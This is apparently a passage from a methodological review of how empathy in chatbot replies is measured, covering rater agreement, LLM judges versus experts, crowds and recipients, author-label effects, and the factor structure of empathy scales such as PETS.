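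Yüceer-Çetiner, Kazan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions*, for which three Turkish surgeons rated 60 chatbot answers about jaw surgery. The surgeons' kappa was 0.93 on a yes-or-no question about whether an answer properly told the patient to see a professional. Their ICC was 0.64 for empathy, rated with the same five labels Ayers's team used, and 0.34 for overall quality. The empathy figure is respectable, but if it describes the average of the three surgeons' ratings, the reliability of one surgeon's rating would be only about 0.37.

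The low figure for interpretations seems to come from one of Kumar's three experts reading the definition differently, which is a more specific problem than vagueness and one that training can fix. The other two experts agreed well with each other on that code (0.62), but this expert agreed poorly with both (0.26 and 0.29). In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026), students with some psychology background attended workshops before coding therapists' remarks, and they reached an ICC of 0.76 on interpretations. That figure is for the average of three raters. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate of about 0.52 for a single student, which is still well above 0.29, though the therapists' remarks may also have been easier to code than Reddit replies.

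### How close the models came to the experts

Comparing the LLM's kappa of 0.60 with the experts' 0.58 favors the LLM. Each expert's 0.58 measures agreement with one other expert, whose scores contain that person's own errors, while the LLM's 0.60 measures agreement with the median of three experts, which is less noisy. Treating these kappas as correlations and the median as an average gives a rough estimate of this advantage. Three raters with a reliability of 0.58 each would have a combined reliability of 0.81, so a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with them at about √(0.58 × 0.81), or 0.68. By that standard, Gemini did well but agreed with the experts less than a fourth expert should.

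It fell furthest short on dismissing emotions, where its kappa with the experts was 0.17. This is a problem for anyone who wants an automatic judge to catch bad replies.

The study also shows only how well LLMs judge human support, because people wrote all the supportive replies in the 200 conversations. Chatbot replies are more uniform and polished, so LLMs may have more trouble ranking them. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that judges built on GPT and Gemini could recognize large differences in empathy between two replies but were less dependable on subtle ones.

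Newer models do not clearly agree with human raters more than older ones do. Chen and colleagues gave identical instructions to six models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' agreement with the student raters ranged only from 0.71 to 0.80 across all the study's measures, which included clients' emotions as well as therapists' empathy. The definitions in the instructions probably matter more than the choice of model.

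### Why crowds disagree with experts

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 sub-components. They found a strong interpretation in half of the EPITOME conversations, while the experts found one in only a fifth of them. In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts rated this a weak exploration because it was superficial and pushed the work of support back onto the person seeking it, but the crowdworker gave it the top score. The same worker also gave the top score for interpretation because the supporter mentioned having reconnected with an old friend, a remark that has little to do with the other person's feelings.

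Experts and crowdworkers disagreed most sharply about dismissiveness. In 48 per cent of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way.

Kumar and colleagues' preprint reports the median agreement between crowd and experts as a kappa of 0.33 in the results but 0.20 in the discussion. The 21 values it lists have a median of 0.33, so 0.33 is the figure to use. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) repeats the general conclusion that the models did much better than non-experts.

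Recruiting more crowdworkers would not make their scores agree with the experts' as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The crowd scores for three of the four datasets were already averages of two or more people, and they still fell short of that level. Brief training did not help much either, since the EPITOME workers had received up to an hour of it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd gave supporters credit for meaning well. If so, crowdworkers tend to inflate scores in the same way, and averaging does not remove an error they share.

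Chi and colleagues found the same problem with replies by GPT-5.6. They asked raters to identify endorsement, which means agreeing with the writer's account of who or what is to blame. A majority vote of lay raters identified only 60 per cent of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified, although it correctly classified 86 per cent of the replies without endorsement. Two LLM judges agreed substantially with the trained raters.

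The crowd is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the experts. An expert applying a definition measures expressed empathy, while a layperson reporting an impression comes closer to measuring perceived empathy. On six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the crowd's answers were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had disclosed the problems. The crowd's scores are poor evidence of whether a reply meets a communication professor's definition, but that doesn't make them poor evidence of empathy in general.

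### Separating noise from real disagreement

A low kappa can mean that raters were careless or that they want different things from a reply. To tell these apart, a researcher can treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + reply + rater + reply-by-rater + error

The reply part is how highly raters in general score a reply. The rater part is how generous a particular rater is. The reply-by-rater part is one rater's liking or dislike for one reply, and error is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same reply again.

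Suppose two raters score the grief reply and its rival, "Your sister's wrong. What was he like?" Rater A gives the grief reply 5 and the rival 2, and rater B does the opposite, so both replies average 3.5. If A and B give the same scores again next week, their disagreement comes from different tastes, not error, and the equal averages hide the fact that each rater likes one reply and dislikes the other. But if A's scores for a single reply swing between 5 and 2 from one occasion to the next, that variation is error, and averaging over more raters or occasions reduces it.

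In the first experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people each rated five pieces of relationship advice from a pool of 100, 50 written by GPT-4 and 50 by people.

| Rating | Share due to the text | Share due to the rater | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Emotional empathy | 19% | 32% | 49% |
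| Motivational empathy | 21% | 29% | 50% |

On all three, ratings depended more on the rater than on the text. The remaining variation mixes raters' tastes with error, and the design cannot separate the two because that would require people to rate the same text more than once.

For cognitive empathy, a single rating therefore has a reliability of about 0.22 as a measure of the text. Averaging three raters would raise that to 0.45, and averaging 15, the number Festor and colleagues aimed for under each authorship label, would raise it to 0.80. These shares probably understate the differences among ordinary texts, because Festor and colleagues chose the pieces that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, and their calculation leaves out the average gap between GPT-4's advice and people's.

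Differences in raters' generosity are the easiest kind of disagreement to deal with. If every rater scores every reply, a harsh rater lowers all the scores equally and the ranking stays the same. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compute two kinds of ICC. One measures only whether judges put replies in the same order, and the other also measures whether they give the same scores. A judge who always gives one point more than everyone else lowers only the second. A developer choosing between two drafts needs only the order, while a hospital that requires an average of 4 before deployment needs the scores to mean the same thing whoever gives them.

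It is less clear how much of the remaining disagreement reflects taste. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* found that users differed widely in the scores they gave but tended to agree on which of several replies to the same question was more empathic. This suggests that they differed in how generously they scored rather than in taste. However, the replies included deliberately empathic and unempathic versions, and people with quite different tastes could agree about those.

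In the pilot for *EMPA* (2026), by contrast, annotators disagreed substantially when asked to judge replies as if they were a particular character, such as an elite climber or someone with profound self-loathing. The paper notes that the same reply may comfort one person and seem patronizing to another. But annotators who knew nothing about a character's life also fell back on stereotypes, and their scores drifted over time, which surely explains some of the disagreement. Ratings from people who match each character, the paper's preferred remedy, would show how much of it was a matter of taste, but the paper describes this approach as rarely realistic.

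Averaging scores can also make an LLM judge look better at judging single replies than it is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of traits such as guardedness and deference. Correlations between the human and LLM ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 on individual samples of text, but rose substantially once the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 25 models. The study did not measure empathy, but averaging affects empathy scores in the same way. A judge could therefore be good enough to rank chatbots but not to identify an individual reply that hurt someone.

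### Whether the rater's background matters

Festor and colleagues found that raters' age, sex and self-reported empathy made no significant difference to their empathy ratings in either of two experiments. In both experiments, however, people with more positive attitudes to AI gave higher ratings on all three kinds of empathy. The reported effect covers human-written and AI-written advice together, so these people may favour AI or may rate all advice generously.

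*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) recruited a demographically balanced panel to rate excerpts from conversations between doctors and patients. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34 for the doctor's empathy, which was among the highest for any of the panel's ratings; the lowest was 0.24. Agreement this low could reflect real differences between demographic groups, but it doesn't show that they exist, because less varied panels often agree no more than this.

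There is even less evidence on whether raters from different cultures agree. The Turkish surgeons agreed with one another moderately well, but nobody from elsewhere rated the same answers. *HEART* notes that its conversations are mainly in English and reflect Western norms of emotional expression. Raters from one culture could agree closely and still be measuring a local idea of good manners, so it would be worth comparing raters across cultures before anyone applies one empathy leaderboard worldwide.

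### When judges agree because they share a bias

*HEART* compared the choices of human judges with those of LLM judges from three developers.

| Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People with people | 79.5% |
| People with LLM judges | 78.7% |
| LLM judges with one another | 85.9% on average |
| People with LLM judges, ambiguous cases only | 61.3% |

These percentages include agreement by chance. *HEART* also reports a multi-rater kappa of 0.67 among its human judges. That is consistent with the 79.5 per cent agreement if judges could choose either reply or a tie, and if ties were about as common as in its comparisons between people and models (17.4 per cent). Chance agreement would then be about 37 per cent. A kappa of 0.67 is good for a judgment of this kind, and higher than Kumar's experts reached on most of their questions. Choosing between two replies also avoids the problem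 that some judges score more generously than others.

The drop to 61.3 per cent is stronger evidence about the cases than about the LLM judges, even though chance alone would produce about 50 per cent with two options. *HEART* counts a case as ambiguous when its five human judges reached no clear consensus and the LLM judges' own ratings were mixed. When people split three to two, one changed mind reverses the majority, so a second panel of five people might not have matched the first much more often than the LLM judges did.

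The LLM judges agreed with each other more often than they agreed with people, or than people agreed among themselves, but this agreement is harder to interpret. It may simply reflect the rubric, which only the LLM judges had. Or the models may share preferences that people lack because they learned from similar text. When the LLM judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm replies that were not specific to the conversation.

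Where a task has known answers, researchers can measure how much LLM judges share their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did so for a task that included spotting contradictions. If k judges make errors that correlate c on average, their combined evidence is worth this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

The nine judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent judges would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the panel could never be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

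Mixing models from different developers reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Error correlations were 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, and averaged 0.24 between different models. Changing the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors either.

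Neither paper studied empathy, where the correlations could be higher or lower. Researchers could count those 51 unanimous mistakes only because they had an answer key, which empathy researchers lack. If every LLM judge overrated the same stock phrase, their agreement would look like excellent reliability.

There are signs that language models tend to give higher scores than human raters do. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of AI explanations of medical diagnoses, GPT gave its own replies higher empathy scores than human annotators did, and the gap was wider where the humans disagreed more. The paper attributes this to the model's bias towards its own output, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Badawi and colleagues removed every case in which a judge scored a model from its own family, and their four LLM judges still scored systematically higher than three experts with psychiatric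 training. The judges were dependable when rating how much guidance and information a reply gave, but less precise when rating empathy.

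## Whether the person helped sees what observers see

Outside raters can agree perfectly about the grief reply and still be wrong about how the mourner felt when reading it. Researchers of human empathy have worked on this problem for longer, because in a medical consultation they can ask the helper, the recipient and an observer.

### Doctors, patients and observers

In *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) asked the helper, the person helped and an observer about the same encounters. An OSCE is a practical exam in which medical students see people trained to play patients. In Geneva, 56 students each had an 18-minute session with a simulated patient, who hinted that she was worried while describing her symptoms. The student and the patient then scored the student's empathy from 1 to 10, and an experienced communication teacher did the same from a video. The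 patient and the teacher also filled in a five-item questionnaire.

| Whose ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student and patient | 0.16 |
| Student and teacher | 0.18 |
| Patient and teacher, single score | 0.44 |
| Patient and teacher, questionnaire | 0.63 |

With 56 students, the first two figures are too small to distinguish from zero. Most students gave themselves a 6, 7 or 8, so their scores had little variation that could correlate with anything else. The patients and the teacher agreed moderately, and more closely on the questionnaire than on the single question.

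The teacher and the patients may also have been responding to different things. The teacher's single score correlated 0.56 with a count of the student's empathic remarks, while the patients' scores correlated only 0.27 with it. However, the teacher was one of the two people who coded those remarks, so the teacher's opinion of each student may have influenced both measures and raised the correlation.

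Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap with real patients in *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*. They compared 51 Brazilian physicians' self-rated empathy with ratings from 945 of their patients. The physicians' total scores correlated 0.23 with one patient scale and 0.01 with the CARE scale, neither of which was statistically significant. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients’ assessments of physicians-in-training empathy*, which covered 86 trainees and 566 patients, found only one weak correlation, of 0.24.

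These doctors described their empathy in general, not in a particular consultation, so the gap is less surprising than the one in Geneva. Bernardo's more important figure for chatbots is the correlation between the two patient scales. It was only 0.56, although the same people filled in both scales after the same consultation and the estimate already allows for measurement error. Researchers who ask recipients about empathy therefore still have to choose their questions carefully.

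Helpers are no better at judging themselves in text conversations. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people type supportive messages to LLMs playing someone who had, for example, lost a job. Of these people, 87 per cent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but an LLM judge agreed in only 9 per cent of cases. A strict judge could explain that gap, but not why the two sets of scores were almost unrelated. On three questions, the supporters' ratings accounted for at most 2.7 per cent of the variation in the judge's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. The judge's scores were more in line with human observers' opinions, correlating 0.75 with a ranking based on the choices of 150 people who compared pairs of the conversations.

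The paper suggests that recipients are generous and may feel heard as soon as they detect an intention to comfort them. The experiment could not test this, because an LLM played every recipient.

### Whether experts or crowds come closer to the recipient

Most published chatbot empathy scores come from observers, so it matters which observers best predict what recipients feel. Kumar and colleagues compared expert and crowd ratings with those of the people who had disclosed the problems. The crowd came closer than the experts on six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. The median kappa with the disclosers was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

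One explanation is that experts miss something recipients feel. An expert may mark down a clumsy reply that breaks a rule of good listening, while the person who receives it is touched that somebody tried. Another, raised by Kumar and colleagues, is that disclosers and crowdworkers both inflate their scores to seem nice. Their ratings would then look alike without reflecting any shared insight into the replies.

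The arithmetic of kappa helps here. With squared weights, which Kumar and colleagues used, it can be rewritten as:

kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (average of A − average of B)²)

Covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose three disclosers rate the replies they received 5, 6 and 7 out of 7 for making them feel understood, and an expert rates the same replies 2, 3 and 4. The expert ranks the replies in the same order as the disclosers, but kappa is only 0.13 because the expert's average is three points lower.

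Inflation could therefore explain why the experts did worse than the crowd, but it cannot by itself explain the crowd's 0.33. If disclosers and crowdworkers had added a point or two to every score without agreeing on which replies were better, the covariance and kappa would both be zero. The crowd must have recognized, at least in part, which replies the disclosers found better. Ordinary correlations, which ignore differences in averages, would show whether the experts did so equally well.

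Still, 0.33 is too low for a crowd's ratings to replace the recipient's. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because researchers can average a crowd's scores, but each reply has only one recipient, whose single rating also depends on mood and scoring habits. The comparison leaves out AI-written replies, which the disclosers often preferred, so it doesn't show how well a crowd would predict the feelings of someone who received one.

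Recipients can also fail to notice differences that a chatbot's designers built in deliberately. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of an exercise coach on WhatsApp. They told the first not to be empathic, left the second with GPT-4o's ordinary manner, and had the third look for openings such as "I could have done better" and respond as a health professional might. The 13 people who used the coaches over six weeks struggled to tell the versions apart, and often rated the unempathic one as more engaging and useful.

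Li and colleagues conclude that non-experts' reports of perceived empathy may not be reliable enough to use alone. Their study is very small, and the versions may have been too similar. But if the construct is perceived empathy, the users can't really be wrong about it. If they didn't notice a difference in wording, the versions differed only in expressed empathy.

### Users' ratings of their own chatbot conversations

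*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected empathy ratings from the people talking to the chatbot. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations about their own tasks and problems. Each employee used one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, without knowing which. They rated the empathy of each reply from 1 to 5, overall and in seven categories, or marked empathy as not relevant, which they did for just over half of the replies.

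| Category | What the user judges | What one user praised or criticized |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Whether the chatbot recognizes my feelings | Praised: naming the pressure of supporting a family |
| Cognitive understanding | Whether it grasps my point of view and goals | Criticized: needing four rounds of feedback to produce a usable fitness plan |
| Response appropriateness | Whether it adapts to me, including when to advise | Criticized: "jumping to solutions right away" |
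| Prosocial expression | Whether it shows concern and a wish to help | Criticized: telling someone distressed about suing their sister that it couldn't help |
| Interest | Whether it is curious and attentive | Praised: asking for more information before starting a summary |
| Contextual understanding | Whether it considers my circumstances | Criticized: giving generic suggestions to someone describing possible depression |
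| Relational continuity | Whether it remembers and uses earlier details | Praised: recalling that a user had cut dog walks short |

An observer might have predicted most of these reactions, but not all. One user took a stock disclaimer that the examples were "simplified" as a sign that the chatbot was considering the request from several perspectives, but an observer could easily have read the disclaimer as boilerplate.

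To see how much depended on the individual, Suh and colleagues modelled the overall ratings that users gave after each conversation. Factors including the chatbot, the topic, and the user's age, mood, personality and attitudes to AI together explained 29 per cent of the variation. Giving each user a separate baseline raised this to 50 per cent. Lasting differences between users therefore accounted for about another 20 per cent, beyond what a long set of questionnaires had captured. Some of that 20 per cent may reflect differences in the quality of the conversations rather than in how generously users scored them, because each user brought different problems.

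Rating at least one reply "poor" or "very poor" was associated with an overall rating 0.66 points lower. This may mean that one bad reply lowers the user's opinion of the whole conversation. But the same person gave both ratings, so an irritable user could produce the same pattern.

Suh and colleagues also had GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and predict the users' ratings, using the definitions of the seven categories. It chose the correct level out of five 48.7 per cent of the time. That is barely better than always answering "very good", which would have been right 46.7 per cent of the time because 314 of the conversations belonged in that top level. The rank correlation between the model's predictions and the users' ratings, 0.369, is more informative. It shows that a transcript contains some of what users respond to. The correlation might be higher if researchers compared only conversations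 by the same user, because differences in how generously users rate would no longer affect it.

In an older study, users reversed the usual result and rated people as more empathetic than chatbots. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 conversations about news articles, 96 with chatbots built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and 59 between two people. Users rated whether their partner "had genuine empathy" from 1 to 7, giving people an average of 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. But the users who also rated the quality of the conversation gave chatbots higher scores for it.

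The study differed from the usual ones in too many other ways to show that observers favour chatbots while participants favour people. The chatbots' messages began with "Bot:", and their instructions limited them to two sentences. The word "genuine" can also lead users to judge what the chatbot is, as well as what it wrote. On a scale from 0 to 4, the gap between people and chatbots was wider when users judged whether their partner had felt similar emotions (2.37 for people, 1.62 for chatbots) than when they judged whether their partner could see their point of view (2.66 and 2.33).

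The visible label may not fully explain why users rated the chatbots lower. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the conversations without telling it which partners were chatbots, and it also gave the chatbots lower scores. Software trained on EPITOME codes found that the chatbots expressed more emotional reactions than people did but far fewer interpretations, so users may have noticed warmth without much insight. But GPT-4o's scores are weak support for any explanation, because they hardly correlated with users' ratings of individual partners (0.20 for people and 0.06 for chatbots).

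### When the same words have a different author

Researchers can isolate the effect of the label by keeping the source of the replies constant and changing only what recipients believe about it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, an AI wrote every reply. Participants described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds, some believing that an AI was writing to them and others that another participant was.

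Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. They also reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Even when replies were labeled as human, participants rated them lower if they suspected the supposed writer had used AI.

The standardized difference in the first study was 0.34, a little under two-thirds of the pooled advantage of AI-written text (0.54). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study as a class project with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a difference of 0.47 among 272 participants. The effect therefore doesn't seem limited to one older model. The effect also means that a perceived-empathy score depends on more than the text.

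The replies in these studies varied because each responded to a different experience. Festor and colleagues instead put different labels on the same pieces of relationship advice and found a smaller effect. The table gives average ratings out of 5 from their first experiment.

| Rating | Human advice, labelled human | GPT-4 advice, labelled human | GPT-4 advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
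| Emotional empathy | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

The AI label lowered ratings of GPT-4's advice by 0.11 to 0.20 points, and none of the label's overall effects on empathy was statistically significant. But participants may have paid little attention to the label, since Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of 931 people because they could not correctly recall their instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 and overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. Its effects on cognitive and motivational empathy did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance.

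Festor's participants were also observers, reading advice meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin's had just disclosed something of their own. People probably care more about who is listening when they are the ones talking. But the studies differ in other ways, including Festor's choice of unusually human-sounding texts. Giving recipients and observers the same labelled replies would test this explanation better.

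There is a good case for treating the label effect as bias. A teacher who marks an essay down after seeing the name on it has made a mistake, because the essay has not changed. Similarly, advice about a break-up does not get worse because a machine wrote it, yet Festor's participants rated its quality lower when it was labelled as AI. The human label in Rubin's studies was also false, so the higher scores partly reflected gratitude to a person who did not exist.

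The opposing argument is that a message's meaning depends partly on its author. A recipient can learn something about a friend's feelings from "I feel really sad for you," but the same words from a chatbot may be only a conventional phrase. If human empathy signals future commitment, as *Empathy as a predictive signal* argues, a recipient who gives a chatbot less credit for the same words is using relevant information.

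If this account is right, the label should matter most for shared feeling and care, whereas a general prejudice against machines should lower every rating. The evidence mostly fits the first pattern. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies emphasizing emotional sharing and care. In Zhao's replication, the label made a significant difference to affective and motivational empathy but not to cognitive empathy. The lower ratings of quality in Festor's second experiment do not fit this pattern, so some prejudice is probably also involved.

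The label effect is an error in a measure of expressed empathy, so researchers are right to hide who wrote the reply when measuring it. Perceived empathy includes what the recipient thinks of the author, so its score should include the label effect, except for any part that is simple prejudice. Researchers who want to know how a chatbot's users feel should tell participants truthfully that a chatbot is replying.

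In many of the comparisons that chatbots win, raters aren't told who wrote the replies, but people who open a chatbot app usually know they are talking to a chatbot. In Festor's first experiment, when GPT-4's advice and the human advice were both labeled as human, GPT-4 led by 0.60 points on cognitive empathy and 0.36 on motivational empathy. With truthful labels, those leads fell to 0.40 and 0.17, and its deficit on emotional empathy grew from 0.12 to 0.23. If recipients care more than observers about who is replying, their ratings would move further in the same direction.

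## Whether the subscales measure different things

Festor and colleagues reported GPT-4's results for cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy separately. Three scores add almost nothing to a single score if raters form one impression of a reply and repeat it on every question instead of judging each kind of empathy separately.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis infers underlying dimensions, called factors, from how answers to different questions correlate. Suppose several hundred people rate replies to mourners on accuracy about feelings, grasp of the situation, warmth and concern. Accuracy might rise and fall with grasp, and warmth with concern, while the two pairs are only weakly correlated with each other. Two factors would explain that pattern, but one would be enough if all four ratings rose and fell together.

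An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. When each item depends on only one factor, the model predicts:

correlation between two items = loading of one × correlation between their factors × loading of the other

Two items that load 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor should correlate 0.72, the product of their loadings. If they load on different factors that correlate 0.30, that product is multiplied by 0.30, so the items should correlate only about 0.22.

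Researchers can report just a total score if the subscales all reflect a single factor. A total is misleading when the factors are unrelated, because an accurate but cold reply could get the same total as a warm one that misreads the mourner. Most scales fall between these two cases, so researchers have to work out how much each subscale measures beyond what it shares with the others.

Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to estimate the number of factors in the data. Confirmatory factor analysis tests a grouping of items that they specified beforehand, and fit statistics show how closely the model's predicted correlations match the observed ones. A good fit supports the grouping but doesn't show that the researchers named the factors correctly.

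### Questionnaires about human empathy

Psychologists have struggled to find a stable structure even in people's descriptions of their own empathy. The most widely used questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), has four subscales. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation on the Rationality of the Extant Ways of Scoring*, gave a Chinese version to 533 university students.

| IRI subscale | What it asks about | Correlation with perspective taking |
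|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Seeing things from other people's point of view | – |
| Empathic concern | Sympathy for people in difficulty | 0.31 |
| Fantasy | Absorption in characters in books and films | 0.32 |
| Personal distress | One's own anxiety in tense situations | 0.01 |

Researchers combine these subscales in many ways. Some add up all four, some leave out personal distress, and some pair it with empathic concern and call the result affective empathy. Wang and colleagues tested six such groupings in three versions each, and only two of the 18 models met every conventional standard of fit. One popular scheme adds perspective taking to fantasy to measure cognitive empathy, and empathic concern to personal distress to measure affective empathy. In its basic form, it met none of the standards.

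In the best model, which used only perspective taking and empathic concern, each item depended on a general empathy factor as well as on its own subscale. The general factor accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in the total score, just over the 50 per cent that Wang and colleagues required. They concluded that researchers could report this total, or perspective taking alone, but not empathic concern alone, because more than half of what that subscale reliably measured was the general factor. However, they note that all 18 models, including this one, would have failed slightly stricter standards.

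The Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy (QCAE) has 31 items that form five factors, two of which are supposed to belong to cognitive empathy and three to affective empathy. Gomez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmatory factor analysis and exploratory structural equation modeling of the factor structure*, tested this structure on 203 adults. The five factors fitted well once the model allowed items to load on more than one of them, but none loaded significantly on the broader factor it was supposed to belong to. One affective factor, responsiveness to the feelings of people close by, had a reliability of only 0.25.

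The evidence against the affective grouping is stronger than the evidence against the cognitive one. The three affective factors correlated only 0.14 to 0.24 with one another, so there is little reason to group them. The two cognitive factors correlated 0.61, and may have failed to reach significance partly because the sample was small. Earlier studies reported more favorable results for the QCAE, but most of them summed items in small groups before the analysis, which can hide a poor fit.

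The structure isn't consistent across questionnaires either. In *Self-report empathy scales lack consistency*, Baldner and McGinley gave 855 undergraduates several questionnaires that each had a cognitive and an affective subscale. A model with one cognitive and one affective factor fitted poorly, and an exploratory analysis found several factors that are not essential to empathy.

The weak correlations in these studies suggest that people can have cognitive empathy without much affective empathy, or the reverse. But the studies don't provide a structure that chatbot researchers can simply adopt. Even if they did, self-descriptions might have a different structure from ratings of someone else's text.

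### A scale built for technology

Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) built a new scale in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* because they doubted that people perceive empathy in machines as they do in other people. They interviewed 18 experts and turned the interviews into 100 statements, then used expert ratings and a focus group to reduce these to 38. They recruited 324 people online, who each read or heard one of 18 scenarios and rated the system in it with sliders from 0 to 100. The scenarios came in pairs, such as a robot comforting an anxious patient in a waiting room and a kiosk taking the patient's details.

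An exploratory analysis suggested two factors. Schmidmaier and colleagues kept the 12 items with loadings of at least 0.75 and tested them on 200 people who watched videos of new scenarios. They then dropped two items to improve the fit and confirmed the ten-item version on another 100 people.

Six of the ten PETS items make up the Emotional Responsiveness subscale, including "The system sympathized with me" and "The system expressed emotions". The other four, called Understanding and Trust, cover whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and whether the user trusted it. The total score is the average of all ten items. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports this total for people who completed PETS after using a chatbot. Trust therefore makes up a tenth of that "empathy" score, though someone might trust a tool such as a calculator without finding it empathetic.

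The two subscales don't correspond neatly to affective and cognitive empathy. Emotional Responsiveness includes "The system considered my mental state", which Schmidmaier and colleagues associate with cognitive empathy. How they selected items also made the division look cleaner than it was. "The system understood my perspective" is close to a definition of cognitive empathy, but they removed it because it loaded almost equally on both factors. They also removed "The system cared about me" because its loading of about 0.68 was below their threshold.

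Even after this selection, the two factors correlated at 0.84. Schmidmaier and colleagues report that the two-factor model fitted well, but they don't report whether a single factor would have fitted nearly as well in the confirmatory samples.

Their results for the four video scenarios give better evidence for treating the subscales as separate. The published averages for Understanding and Trust don't match the totals, apparently because someone divided the sum of four items by six, so the table gives corrected averages. Its last column is calculated from the published spreads of the two subscales and the total.

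| What people watched | Emotional Responsiveness | Understanding and Trust | Correlation between the two among people who watched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic robot at a board game | 76 | 75 | 0.88 |
| Training app for the same game | 18 | 56 | 0.51 |
| Empathic voice assistant in an office | 61 | 60 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary office software | 11 | 24 | 0.80 |

People thought the training app understood what they wanted but was emotionally unresponsive, a difference that a single score would not have shown. So the subscales can distinguish useful software from emotionally expressive software. They did much less to distinguish the two empathic systems, which today's chatbots mostly resemble. Each of those systems scored about the same on both subscales.

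The correlations in the last column are harder to attribute to features of the systems, because everyone in a row watched the same video and the differences in their ratings came from the viewers. In three of the four rows, people who gave higher scores on one subscale strongly tended to give higher scores on the other, though the figures are rough with only about 25 viewers per video. These people may have had a generally good or bad impression of the system, or a habit of pushing sliders to the right.

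The contrast between scenarios also inflates the scale's reliability. Whether a viewer saw an empathic or a functional system accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in Emotional Responsiveness. Any set of questions about emotion will look consistent if half the raters watch a blushing robot and the other half watch office notifications. A rough calculation suggests that reliability within each type of system would be about 0.89, which is still good but lower than the reported 0.96. Anyone using the published scores as reference points should also correct the average scores on Understanding and Trust, or a new chatbot will look better than it is.

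### Reading too much into two subscales

*Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* (Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues, 2026) used PETS to score 75 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to questions from young people with melanoma. Two medical students rated every answer on a 10-point version of the scale. ChatGPT averaged 5.35 for Emotional Responsiveness and 6.36 for Understanding and Trust. Copilot and Gemini scored lower, and each averaged about a quarter of a point higher for Understanding and Trust than for Emotional Responsiveness. Jafarnia and colleagues took this to suggest that the chatbots were better at cognitive empathy than at emotional expression.

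The comparison cannot support that conclusion by itself, because some PETS items may be easier to score highly on than others. The training app also scored far higher on Understanding and Trust than on Emotional Responsiveness, but it would be implausible to conclude that it had strong cognitive empathy. Much of ChatGPT's gap came from a question about genetics, where a clear, factual answer could easily make it seem that ChatGPT understood the patient's goals.

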